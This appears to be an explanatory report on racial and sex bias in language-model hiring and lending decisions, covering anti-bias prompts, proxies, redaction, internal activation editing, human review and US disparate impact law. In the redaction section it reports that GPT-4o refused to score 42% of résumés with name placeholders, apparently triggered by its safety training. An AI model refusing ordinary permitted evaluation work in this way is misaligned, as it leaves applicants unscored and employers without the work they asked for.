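Removing the name doesn't solve the problem if other details reveal the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's technology alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's text and an anti-bias prompt, four open-weight models favoured graduates of the Black colleges by averages of 2 to 8 percentage points.

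The gap shrank sharply when the researchers edited the models' internals to weaken their response to race. This suggests that race explains much of the gap, although the colleges also differ in prestige as well as in the racial makeup of their students. The experiment therefore shows that, for these models and colleges, an anti-bias prompt can fail to stop a model from using a proxy. Nobody has shown how well such prompts work for other proxies, such as postcodes or gaps in employment.

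Even a model that perfectly obeyed an instruction not to discriminate would not select men and women at equal rates if more men than women met the job's requirements. A paired audit won't reveal this difference because, as *PopResume* (2026) points out, inserting a demographic cue into a résumé disrupts the natural relationship between that trait and the rest of the applicant's history. An employer could therefore use a prompt to close the gap in its audit and still select far fewer women.

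Karvonen and Marks did address this problem in their third instruction, which asked the model to question requirements that might unnecessarily exclude one group. But this left the model to decide which requirements mattered, and the employer may want to make that decision itself. If a degree requirement excludes more women than men and the job doesn't need a degree, the employer can delete the requirement from the posting.

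A prompt that works with one model may also fail with its replacement. With the same legal reminder and the same Meta text, the racial gap was 12.6 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.5 points for Gemma 3 27B, two sizes of one model. Gao and colleagues, who used no anti-bias prompt, found that the racial gap changed direction between OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. These results suggest that an update could undo a prompt's effect, but neither study tested the same prompt before and after an update. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, recommend that employers repeat their audits whenever the model changes.

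### Do newer models still need the instruction?

Several recent models have shown small gaps without being told to avoid bias. In Gao and colleagues' test, the four models released in 2026 had racial gaps of 0.1 to 1.6 points, all in favour of Black candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in hiring in their September 2026 audit.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested two even newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, in November 2026, using 572 real CVs and full descriptions of 11 jobs. They gave the models no fairness instruction and added no text about company culture. Each model answered seven questions about a candidate's skills, experience and education, and a fixed formula turned the answers into a score out of 100. The researchers stated the candidate's sex, ethnicity or region of origin at the top of the CV, or put a name there instead. No group's average score differed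 from the comparison group's by more than 0.33 points, and none of the differences was significant.

The scores varied a good deal from run to run, even for identical CVs. On average, a single run left out 18% of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's usual five-person shortlists, and 30% of those on GPT-6 Luna's. Changing the demographic cue altered the shortlists by a similar amount or less. Such noise can hide a small bias. Luna's scores varied enough that the study could have missed an average difference of up to about half a point, though it would probably have detected one of several points.

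These results suggest that some current models need less correction than Claude 2.0 did. But the models in Karvonen and Marks's study also looked nearly unbiased in the simple test, and showed large gaps only when given a longer prompt or a stricter standard. Ul Haq and colleagues made their test more realistic than that simple one by including full job descriptions, but they didn't include culture text or a "top 10%" rule.

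As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the added-context test on models released this year. *Biases in the Blind Spot* comes closest, but it used models from 2025 and a single job description. An employer can run the test on its own system by submitting paired applications with its real company text and selection standard, with and without the anti-bias prompt, and repeating each request several times.

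## What other safeguards are there, and how well do they work?

An anti-bias prompt leaves the applicant's race or sex in the text and relies on the model to ignore it. An employer can instead delete the information before the model reads the application, or edit the model so that the information has less effect. It can also have people check the results, or change the task it gives the model. Deleting names stops bias from the names themselves, but the rest of an application often reveals the applicant's race or sex.

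### Removing names

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared redacting names with telling models to ignore gender. The researchers converted 60 real American résumés into the standard Japanese format and submitted each one under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the applicants from 1 to 10. Applicants with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the models were told to disregard names and gender, the difference was 0.14 points, which was not a significant change. The researchers then used a filter to replace names with placeholders. It caught every name, and the difference nearly disappeared.

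The experiment's design guaranteed that last result, because the two versions of each résumé differed only by name and became identical once the filter removed the names. The models still gave different scores to 17% of these identical pairs, even with the temperature set to zero. The experiment shows that software can find Japanese names reliably and that removing them doesn't otherwise raise or lower scores, but it can't show how well redaction works on real applications, where men's and women's résumés differ in more than their names.

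Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the applications that contained the placeholder, apparently because the placeholder triggered the model's safety training. An employer that redacts names should therefore check that every applicant still gets a score.

### What a redacted résumé still reveals

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested models with 100 nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The study added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with one of four ethnic groups and with men or women. Models could identify ethnicity and gender from these details, scoring above 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

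Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the list of languages alone, but it needed several clues to identify gender. It scored 0.47 on gender with only the languages, 0.77 after the activities were added, 0.86 after the volunteering and 0.98 after the hobbies. An employer could delete the languages as easily as the name, but it would have to delete most of the personal details to hide an applicant's gender.

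Deleting languages from a résumé may not hide the applicant's ethnicity either. In *Beyond the Name*, all 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney listed English as the only language. They differed only in a few sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine models identified the applicant's background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the sentences were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the hints were subtle.

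A model that can infer an applicant's background might not use it. In *Beyond the Name*, average scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found a larger effect by counting how often each group's résumés got the top score for a job. That rate differed by 6 or 7 percentage points on average between the best- and worst-placed groups. Résumés with details associated with Chinese and White men usually did best, and those with details associated with Malay and Indian applicants did worst.

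The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement, because a one-point difference barely changes an average but can decide who ranks first. The Singapore details were also deliberately stereotyped, and some, such as experience in a robotics club, could be relevant to the job. But in a smaller test where only the stated language differed, all four models chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

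Some details that reveal an applicant's race are also qualifications. In Karvonen and Marks's test of nameless résumés, membership of a historically Black college's alumni network was enough to create a gap, although the researchers had chosen colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. An employer could delete mentions of alumni networks, but many employers want to know where an applicant studied.

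Writing style is even harder to remove, because someone would have to rewrite the text, and rewriting can change the facts. This may have happened in some of the complaints that Priest had language models rewrite. An applicant could lose the job because of such an error in a cover letter.

### Internal editing, step by step

*Internal editing* changes a language model's *activations* while it runs, so that a concept such as race affects its output less. Activations are lists of numbers that the model uses to represent each piece of text and updates in a series of layers. The method relies on the finding that these numbers often shift in a similar way, called a *direction*, whenever a particular concept is present.

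Karvonen and Marks carried out the edit in four steps, here for race:

1. Run the model on short texts about White people and about Black people. Average the activations for each group to get two lists, **r**₁ and **r**₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that the most variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the list to a length of 1. This gives the direction **u**.
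3. Find where each group's average lies along that direction by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, written **r** · **u**. The midpoint is *b* = (**r**₁ · **u** + **r**₂ · **u**) / 2.
4. When the model reads an application, move each activation **v** to the midpoint along that direction:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

They made this change in every layer and for every piece of text, and did the same for sex.

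Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average activation is (8, 9) for White names and (2, 1) for Black names. The difference is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The White average lies at 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 12 along this direction and the Black average at 2, so the midpoint is 7.

Suppose the model reads the same résumé under two names. Under the White name, the activation is (10, 5), which lies at 10 along the direction, 3 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (8.2, 2.6). Under the Black name, the activation is (7, 1), which lies at 5, 2 below the midpoint. The edit adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and also gives (8.2, 2.6). The model would then process both versions identically. In a real model, a name can also change the activations in ways that a single direction doesn't capture,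 so some difference may remain.

A simpler edit would set the position along the direction to zero. In the example, that would move (10, 5) to (4, −3), far from the average of either group. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on the Gemma 3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

### How well internal editing works

Karvonen and Marks tested the midpoint edit on four open-weight models, using the longer prompts where anti-bias instructions had failed. Before the edit, the average racial gap with Meta's text was as high as 11.6 points. Afterwards, gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. They had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and reduced the gap between graduates of different colleges.

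To see whether the edit damaged the models, the researchers measured their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still picks the better-qualified applicant, which matters more to an employer.

The edit also changed how many applicants the models approved. With Meta's text, Gemma 3 12B's approval rate rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect correcting bias, but this can't explain the whole increase. Before the edit, the model approved about 59% of Black candidates, the group it favoured. Raising White candidates to the same rate would have brought the overall rate to only about 59%. An employer that edits a model should therefore also reconsider its cut-off.

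Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two much smaller models. Given invented university applications, Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. To find the part of the activations that represented race, they copied parts from one applicant to another and checked whether the decision changed as if they had swapped the names. They then replaced the part they found with its average across racial groups.

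This reduced the variation in decisions between racial groups by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. But it also reversed the gap in admissions, where the model now admitted 63% of applicants with Black names and 58% of those with White names. An edit developed for admissions also worked in hiring, but it cut the admission rate from 41% to 4% when the researchers presented the same kind of application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. In the other model, Llama 3.2 3B, editing reduced bias in admissions by 32% but failed in hiring.

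The two studies edited the models differently, which may explain the results. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 activation dimensions, in one layer and only at the end of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks made a much narrower change in every layer and throughout the text. They also used larger models. Anyone who uses the method should test it on the exact prompt they plan to use.

Internal editing requires access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An employer can edit an open-weight model on its own computers, but not a model such as Claude or GPT that it uses through the developer's service. Karvonen and Marks could test Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini only with prompts. They also compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, so their results don't show whether editing would reduce bias based on age or disability.

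### Equal decisions with unequal activations

A model can treat two groups equally while its activations still differ between them. Tripathy and Buckmann, of the Bank of England, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a White name and the other a Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

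The researchers then measured the average difference in activations between the two groups. Its length grew from almost zero in the first of the model's 48 layers to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even near its peak, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations as a whole.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the activations:

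**v**′ = **v** + *k* × (average for Black names − average for White names)

The model originally approved 32 of 100 sampled applicants with White names. With *k* at 40 and the change made in one of the middle layers, it rejected almost all of them. Pushing applicants with Black names the other way had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, the push instead mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black names.

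As a check, the researchers repeated the test using differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. A push in a random direction, as strong as the original, would have been a stricter comparison.

One could reasonably argue that none of this matters if the decisions are equal. A loan officer who notices an applicant's race but doesn't use it has not discriminated, and the same standard could apply to a model. Ordinary use of a model also doesn't involve multiplying the difference between names by 40.

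The best reply is that the decisions were equal only under the conditions tested. Tripathy and Buckmann found that new instructions, even ones that didn't mention race, could make the model approve fewer applicants with Black names. A small amount of further training had the same effect. Karvonen and Marks tested the same model and found that adding Meta's text raised its racial gap in hiring from under 1 point to about 10.

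That gap favoured Black candidates, even though pushing the activations towards Black names had led to rejections. The internal test suggested that race could affect the model's decisions, but it would not have predicted which group would benefit in a different task. Karvonen and Marks also looked for internal signs that a model would later show a gap. They saw a possible correlation but had too few models to be confident, and they could not consistently predict which instructions would fail.

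Tripathy and Buckmann recommend testing both decisions and activations. A lender with limited time would probably learn more by repeating a paired audit with several realistic prompts, because this measures the decisions that applicants would receive.

### Do people correct a biased model?

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, and EU law requires human oversight of some systems. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to racially biased recommendations. Their usable data covered 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans recruited online.

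In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two White applicants and two Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants had similar qualifications, and the fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. Participants who avoided the fifth had to choose both applicants from one group and one from the other. The first round had no recommendations. In the later rounds, participants saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set how often these favoured each group.

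The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose both White applicants. The researchers included equal numbers of well-paid and poorly paid jobs to see whether stereotypes about status affected the choices.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Equal for both groups | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured White applicants | 75% | 70% |
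| Recommended only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants favoured White applicants about as often as the recommendations did, and when it was extreme, they resisted only slightly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. For well-paid jobs, recommendations that excluded White applicants made these participants about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both White applicants.

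Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants. This test measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status, and some employers use it in bias training. Those who took it first were up to 13 percentage points more likely to make choices that went against racial stereotypes. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so this is weak evidence that such training helps.

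The experiment may exaggerate how readily a recruiter would follow a biased system. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so following a recommendation did not mean choosing a worse candidate. Participants also saw each kind of bias only once, whereas a recruiter might notice after 50 shortlists that the system never recommends Black applicants. However, recruiters work under time pressure, and previous hiring experience did not appear to make participants less likely to follow the recommendations.

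The experiment doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a recommendation to hire someone unqualified, because the system never recommended the fifth applicant. Reviewers may do better at that, since Cao and Huang (2022), cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a task is easy. A reviewer may therefore be more useful for checking whether an applicant holds a required licence than for deciding whether a score of 72 is fair.

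Some evidence suggests that human involvement can reduce bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform to compare three ways of finding candidates: recruiters searching a CV database, AI matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and outcomes were fairer when people deliberated more. This is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' study, in which participants also chose White and other applicants about equally often without AI recommendations. People may judge fairly on their own but still follow a biased system when they see its recommendations first.

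An employer could test whether human review works by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. It could also slip in some applications with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. A low rate of disagreement between reviewers and the model isn't enough evidence either way, because it could mean that the model is usually right or that nobody is checking.

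### Scoring against fixed criteria

Reviewers can verify a checklist more easily than an overall score. If the employer decides in advance how much each answer counts, the model is also less able to weigh similar weaknesses differently from one applicant to the next.

Ul Haq and colleagues found no significant differences between groups when they used fixed questions and a formula, but the newer models they tested might have done as well without these. Fixed criteria don't guarantee accuracy either, since the models that Roy and colleagues tested often overlooked missing requirements when filling in a checklist. The criteria can also exclude one group more than another, even if the model applies them consistently.

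### Searching for a less unequal model

Two models can be equally accurate but select different people. Suppose an employer tests two models on 100 men and 100 women, with 50 qualified people in each group:

- Model A selects 60 men, 45 of them qualified, and 40 women, 35 of them qualified.
- Model B selects 50 men and 50 women, with 40 qualified people in each group.

Both models make 40 mistakes, so both are 80% accurate. Model A's selection rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, while Model B selects both at the same rate. Choosing B removes the gap without losing accuracy. Lawyers call a model like B a *less discriminatory alternative*, and the existence of one can matter in American lawsuits.

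Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models *model multiplicity*. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that the models may use different information or give it different weights. They may also produce conflicting decisions about the same person. In the example, B would reject at least ten men whom A selects and select at least ten women whom A rejects.

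*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a model as accurate as their first with less disparate impact. Finding the least discriminatory model possible is much harder. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) likewise says that practitioners can often develop many equally accurate models and choose the one with the least disparate impact.

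This research mainly concerns models that a company trains to predict an outcome such as loan default. An employer that uses a ready-made language model can still compare several models, prompts, scoring formats and sets of job criteria. Accuracy is hard to measure, though, because the employer doesn't know how rejected applicants would have done. If a company tries dozens of versions, one may look fairer by luck, so it should check its choice on applicants it did not use in the search.

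### Different cut-offs for different groups

An employer could also equalise selection rates by giving each group its own cut-off. Suppose a pass mark of 70 selects 40% of men and 30% of women, and the employer lowers the mark for women to 66 so that 40% of them pass too. A woman who scores 68 gets an interview, but a man with the same score doesn't. The employer has treated the man differently because of his sex, which is disparate treatment. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids using different cut-offs for employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

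Replacing Model A with Model B is different because B applies one rule to everyone, although the employer looked at group results when choosing it. Internal editing also applies the same formula to every applicant. Karvonen and Marks used race to find the direction to edit, but the edited model doesn't need an applicant's race as input.

### Monitoring real selection rates

After an organisation starts using a system, it can compare how many people from each group apply and how many reach each stage. This can reveal disparate impact that a paired audit would miss, such as a work-history rule that excludes more women than men. It can also show problems that develop later, for example after the developer updates the model or the mix of applicants changes. *Small Changes, Big Impact* recommends this kind of monitoring in addition to testing before deployment.

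Small employers may not have enough applicants to draw conclusions. If 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women reach the interview stage, the impact ratio is 0.8. But if the system treated both groups alike and they were equally qualified, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about a third of the time. With the same rates and 2,000 applicants in each group, that would happen less than once in 10,000 times. A company with few vacancies could combine several months of data or rely more on paired audits.

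Monitoring requires information about applicants' race, sex or age. A company that redacts applications must store this information separately from the model's input. Some applicants will decline to give it, and they may differ from those who answer.

The company also can't tell what caused a gap in selection rates from the gap alone. To find out, it can run a paired audit to see whether names change the decisions. If they don't, it can check which criteria exclude the most people from the group that does worse, and whether the job requires those criteria. If it records the model's recommendations separately from the final decisions, it can see whether the gap came from the model or from the people reviewing its work.

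## What does disparate impact law require in the United States?

American employers may have to justify a hiring rule that has a disparate impact, and may still lose in court if a less harmful rule would work just as well. The Supreme Court adopted this doctrine for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into law in 1991. Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it, but rejected applicants can still sue.

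### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this to requirements that didn't mention race. Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a standardized intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often than White ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not just the motives.

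The company's motives were open to doubt, though. It had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion critical of the doctrine from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. This history matters because the department argues that the doctrine should apply only where an employer probably meant to discriminate.

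The Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most workers in the cannery jobs were nonwhite and most workers in the other jobs were white. The Court held that this contrast wasn't enough to support a claim, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. Otherwise, it reasoned, many employers would have no practical defence except racial quotas. It also held that the employer only had to offer evidence of a business reason, which the workers then had to prove inadequate.

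The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed the ruling on business reasons, so the employer now has to prove its justification. Claimants must still identify a specific practice, unless they can show that the parts of the decision process can't be separated for analysis. A claim has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
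3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that an equally effective alternative would have less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII sets no minimum size for a disparity. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, under which agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII.

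Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and a résumé-ranking model advances 200 of the women and 280 of the men:

impact ratio = (200 / 1,000) / (280 / 1,000) = 0.20 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71

The ratio is below 0.8, but this doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can still justify the ranking.

The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller disparity can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it involves too few people. To check whether chance could explain the difference here, a statistician would divide it by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 24%:

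*z* = (0.28 − 0.20) / √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.2

If the model treated both groups alike and they were equally qualified, a difference this large would occur less than once in 30,000 times.

With few applicants, the ratio is much less reliable. If 5 of 25 women and 7 of 25 men advance, it is still 0.71, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.86. At a large employer, the ratio can miss a real difference. If 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men advance, the ratio is 0.9, well above the four-fifths threshold, but 500 fewer women than men advance, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

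The ratio of selection rates also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of 8 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.71 when the selection rates are 20% and 28%, but 0.91 when they are 80% and 88%. An employer could often raise its ratio by letting more people through the first screen, without changing how the model ranks anyone.

### How a model can pass a paired audit with a ratio of 0.71

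Suppose the model ignores names but ranks applicants lower if they have spent more than a year out of work. It advances 30% of applicants without such a break and 5% of those with one. Among the applicants, 40% of the women and 8% of the men have had a break.

| | Women advanced | Men advanced |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 180 of 600 | 276 of 920 |
| Career break | 20 of 400 | 4 of 80 |
| All applicants | 200 of 1,000 | 280 of 1,000 |

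Women and men with the same kind of work history advance at the same rate. A paired audit would therefore find no gap, although the impact ratio among the real applicants is 0.71.

A gap in a paired audit is evidence of disparate treatment, which Title VII forbids even if the impact ratio is above 0.8, whereas unequal selection rates among real applicants are evidence of disparate impact.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that men and White people have the same protection from disparate treatment as anyone else. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that they can also bring disparate impact claims, though some legal scholars have disagreed.

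### The three steps for a résumé-ranking model

To challenge the penalty for career breaks, a woman rejected by this model would first have to identify it as the practice that excluded her. Even the employer might not know about it, because nobody wrote it down as a rule. If she obtained the résumés and the model through the court process, an expert could remove the breaks and rank the same applicants again. If women's selection rate then rose to match men's, that would be strong evidence that the penalty caused the disparity. If the expert couldn't isolate a cause, she could argue that the model's parts are inseparable and that the court should treat the whole ranking as one practice.

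The employer might reply that the disparity came from somewhere else, such as a licence that fewer women hold or the recruiters who chose from the ranked list. Records of who passed each stage would help settle this. But the employer couldn't defend a discriminatory first stage by showing that it ultimately hired equal shares of men and women. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written test less often than White candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test pursue their claim.

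At the second step, the employer would have to show that the ranking is related to this particular job. The 1978 guidelines describe three kinds of evidence, which specialists call validation:

- *Criterion-related* evidence shows that scores predict how well people do the work.
- *Content* evidence shows that the procedure represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
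- *Construct* evidence shows that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as leadership, that matters for the job.

Criterion-related evidence suits a résumé ranker best. The employer would need data on how well people worked after they were hired. Data showing only that the model's rankings match past recruiters' decisions would not be enough, because those recruiters may have penalized career breaks for no good reason. The evidence would also have to come from the model and prompt that the employer used.

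The penalty might be defensible for some jobs. A software company could perhaps show that people who have been away from a fast-changing field need months to catch up, but a warehouse operator would find this harder to show.

At the third step, the claimant could propose that the employer delete employment dates, ask directly about recent skills, or use a different model. Both sides should find it easier to look for alternatives to a model's ranking than to a written test, because an employer can rerun a ranking with a new prompt in an afternoon, while developing a new test can take months. Proving that an alternative is equally effective is harder, because data on how rejected applicants would have performed is lacking.

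### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the doctrine in civil rights enforcement. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them.

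The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on 9 June that they were not. It argued that Title VII complies with the Constitution only if courts and agencies interpret it narrowly, as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It didn't conclude that the statute itself is invalid. It set three limits, one for each step of a claim.

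Under the first, an employer could justify a practice by showing only that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and would allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary ones. An employer could probably defend the career-break penalty by saying that recent experience is useful, without any data on performance.

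The second limit is that claimants would have to describe the specific practice in their first filing, include facts that plausibly show it caused the disparity, and later prove that it did. This would be difficult for a rejected applicant who has seen neither the model's scores nor the other résumés.

Under the third limit, the claimant would have to prove that an alternative has less disparate impact and serves the employer's purpose equally well at no greater cost. The employer would win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. A claimant who proposed a different prompt could therefore lose because neither side had good data on its accuracy.

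The office also concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful. It objected that they require employers to look for the cause of a disparity, a burden Title VII puts on the claimant, and require far more proof of validity than the statute does. The guidelines list 34 pieces of documentation as essential for criterion-related evidence alone. The opinion doesn't discuss the four-fifths rule separately, but the rule is part of the framework the office rejects.

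The first limit is the hardest to reconcile with existing law. The office's examples of presumptively job-related requirements include aptitude tests and high school graduation, which closely resemble the two requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. A presumption in the employer's favour is also in tension with the 1991 Act, in which Congress deliberately required employers to prove their justification.

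The office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court may eventually treat Title VII the same way. But *Callais* interpreted a different statute, and Title VII's text sets out the steps of a disparate impact claim.

### What employers still have to worry about

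The opinion doesn't repeal the 1991 Act or overrule *Griggs*, and it doesn't bind the courts. Lawyers and economists told Bloomberg Law that it can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Applicants can therefore still bring disparate impact claims against employers, and in some cases against software vendors. The office said its opinion doesn't cover age discrimination, for which a separate statute and a 2005 Supreme Court ruling allow disparate impact claims.

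The guidelines never had the force of a statute. The EEOC (2026) notes in its regulatory plan that its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, records and reporting. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove a familiar standard, but employers would still have to justify in court practices that have a disparate impact.

Under the opinion, no federal agency investigates, so bringing a case depends more on individual applicants, who rarely know how a model treated everyone else. Economists who analyse employers' data told Bloomberg Law that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years, though they advised companies to keep collecting the figures. An employer that stops measuring selection rates saves money, but it may have no records to support its defence if it is later sued over its system.

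Agencies have gone further since July 2026:

- On 6 July, the EEOC's withdrawal of its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action took place, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm.
- Later that month, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their workforce.
- The Education Department also dropped its disparate impact rule for schools in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
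- The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the 1978 guidelines from its regulations. Federal agencies must still use job-related procedures, according to OPM. The change took effect on 31 July, and NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* describes its practical impact on private employers as limited.
- By 11 August, when Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, covered the change, the Federal Trade Commission had given up disparate impact cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
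- On 28 October, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records. The vote was 2 to 1, as reported by Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The EEOC noted that employers need not abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance.

The EEOC has also asked the White House to review its proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have withdrawn them.

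### Lending after the change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in consumer and business credit, including mortgages, car loans and credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. From 1977, the regulation recognized an "effects test", which applied the doctrine from *Griggs* to lending.

The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule it published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. They also may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy for one if they designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage a group, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

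The remaining ban on proxies applies only to intentional discrimination. Suppose a car lender uses a model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes, which excludes more Black applicants than White ones. An applicant could have challenged the scores under the old regulation because of their effect, but under the new one would need evidence that the lender meant to disadvantage Black borrowers. Such evidence would be hard to find if the model had learned the pattern from its training data and nobody at the lender had noticed.

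Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate impact claims. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January to remove its disparate impact rules (HUD, 2026). But removing them wouldn't overturn the Court's ruling, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

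The Fair Housing Act covers traits such as race, sex and disability but, unlike the credit statute, not age or marital status. A mortgage model that disadvantaged older people through a neutral rule would therefore fall outside it. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, disparate impact claims now depend mainly on state law, unless a federal court rejects the CFPB's interpretation.

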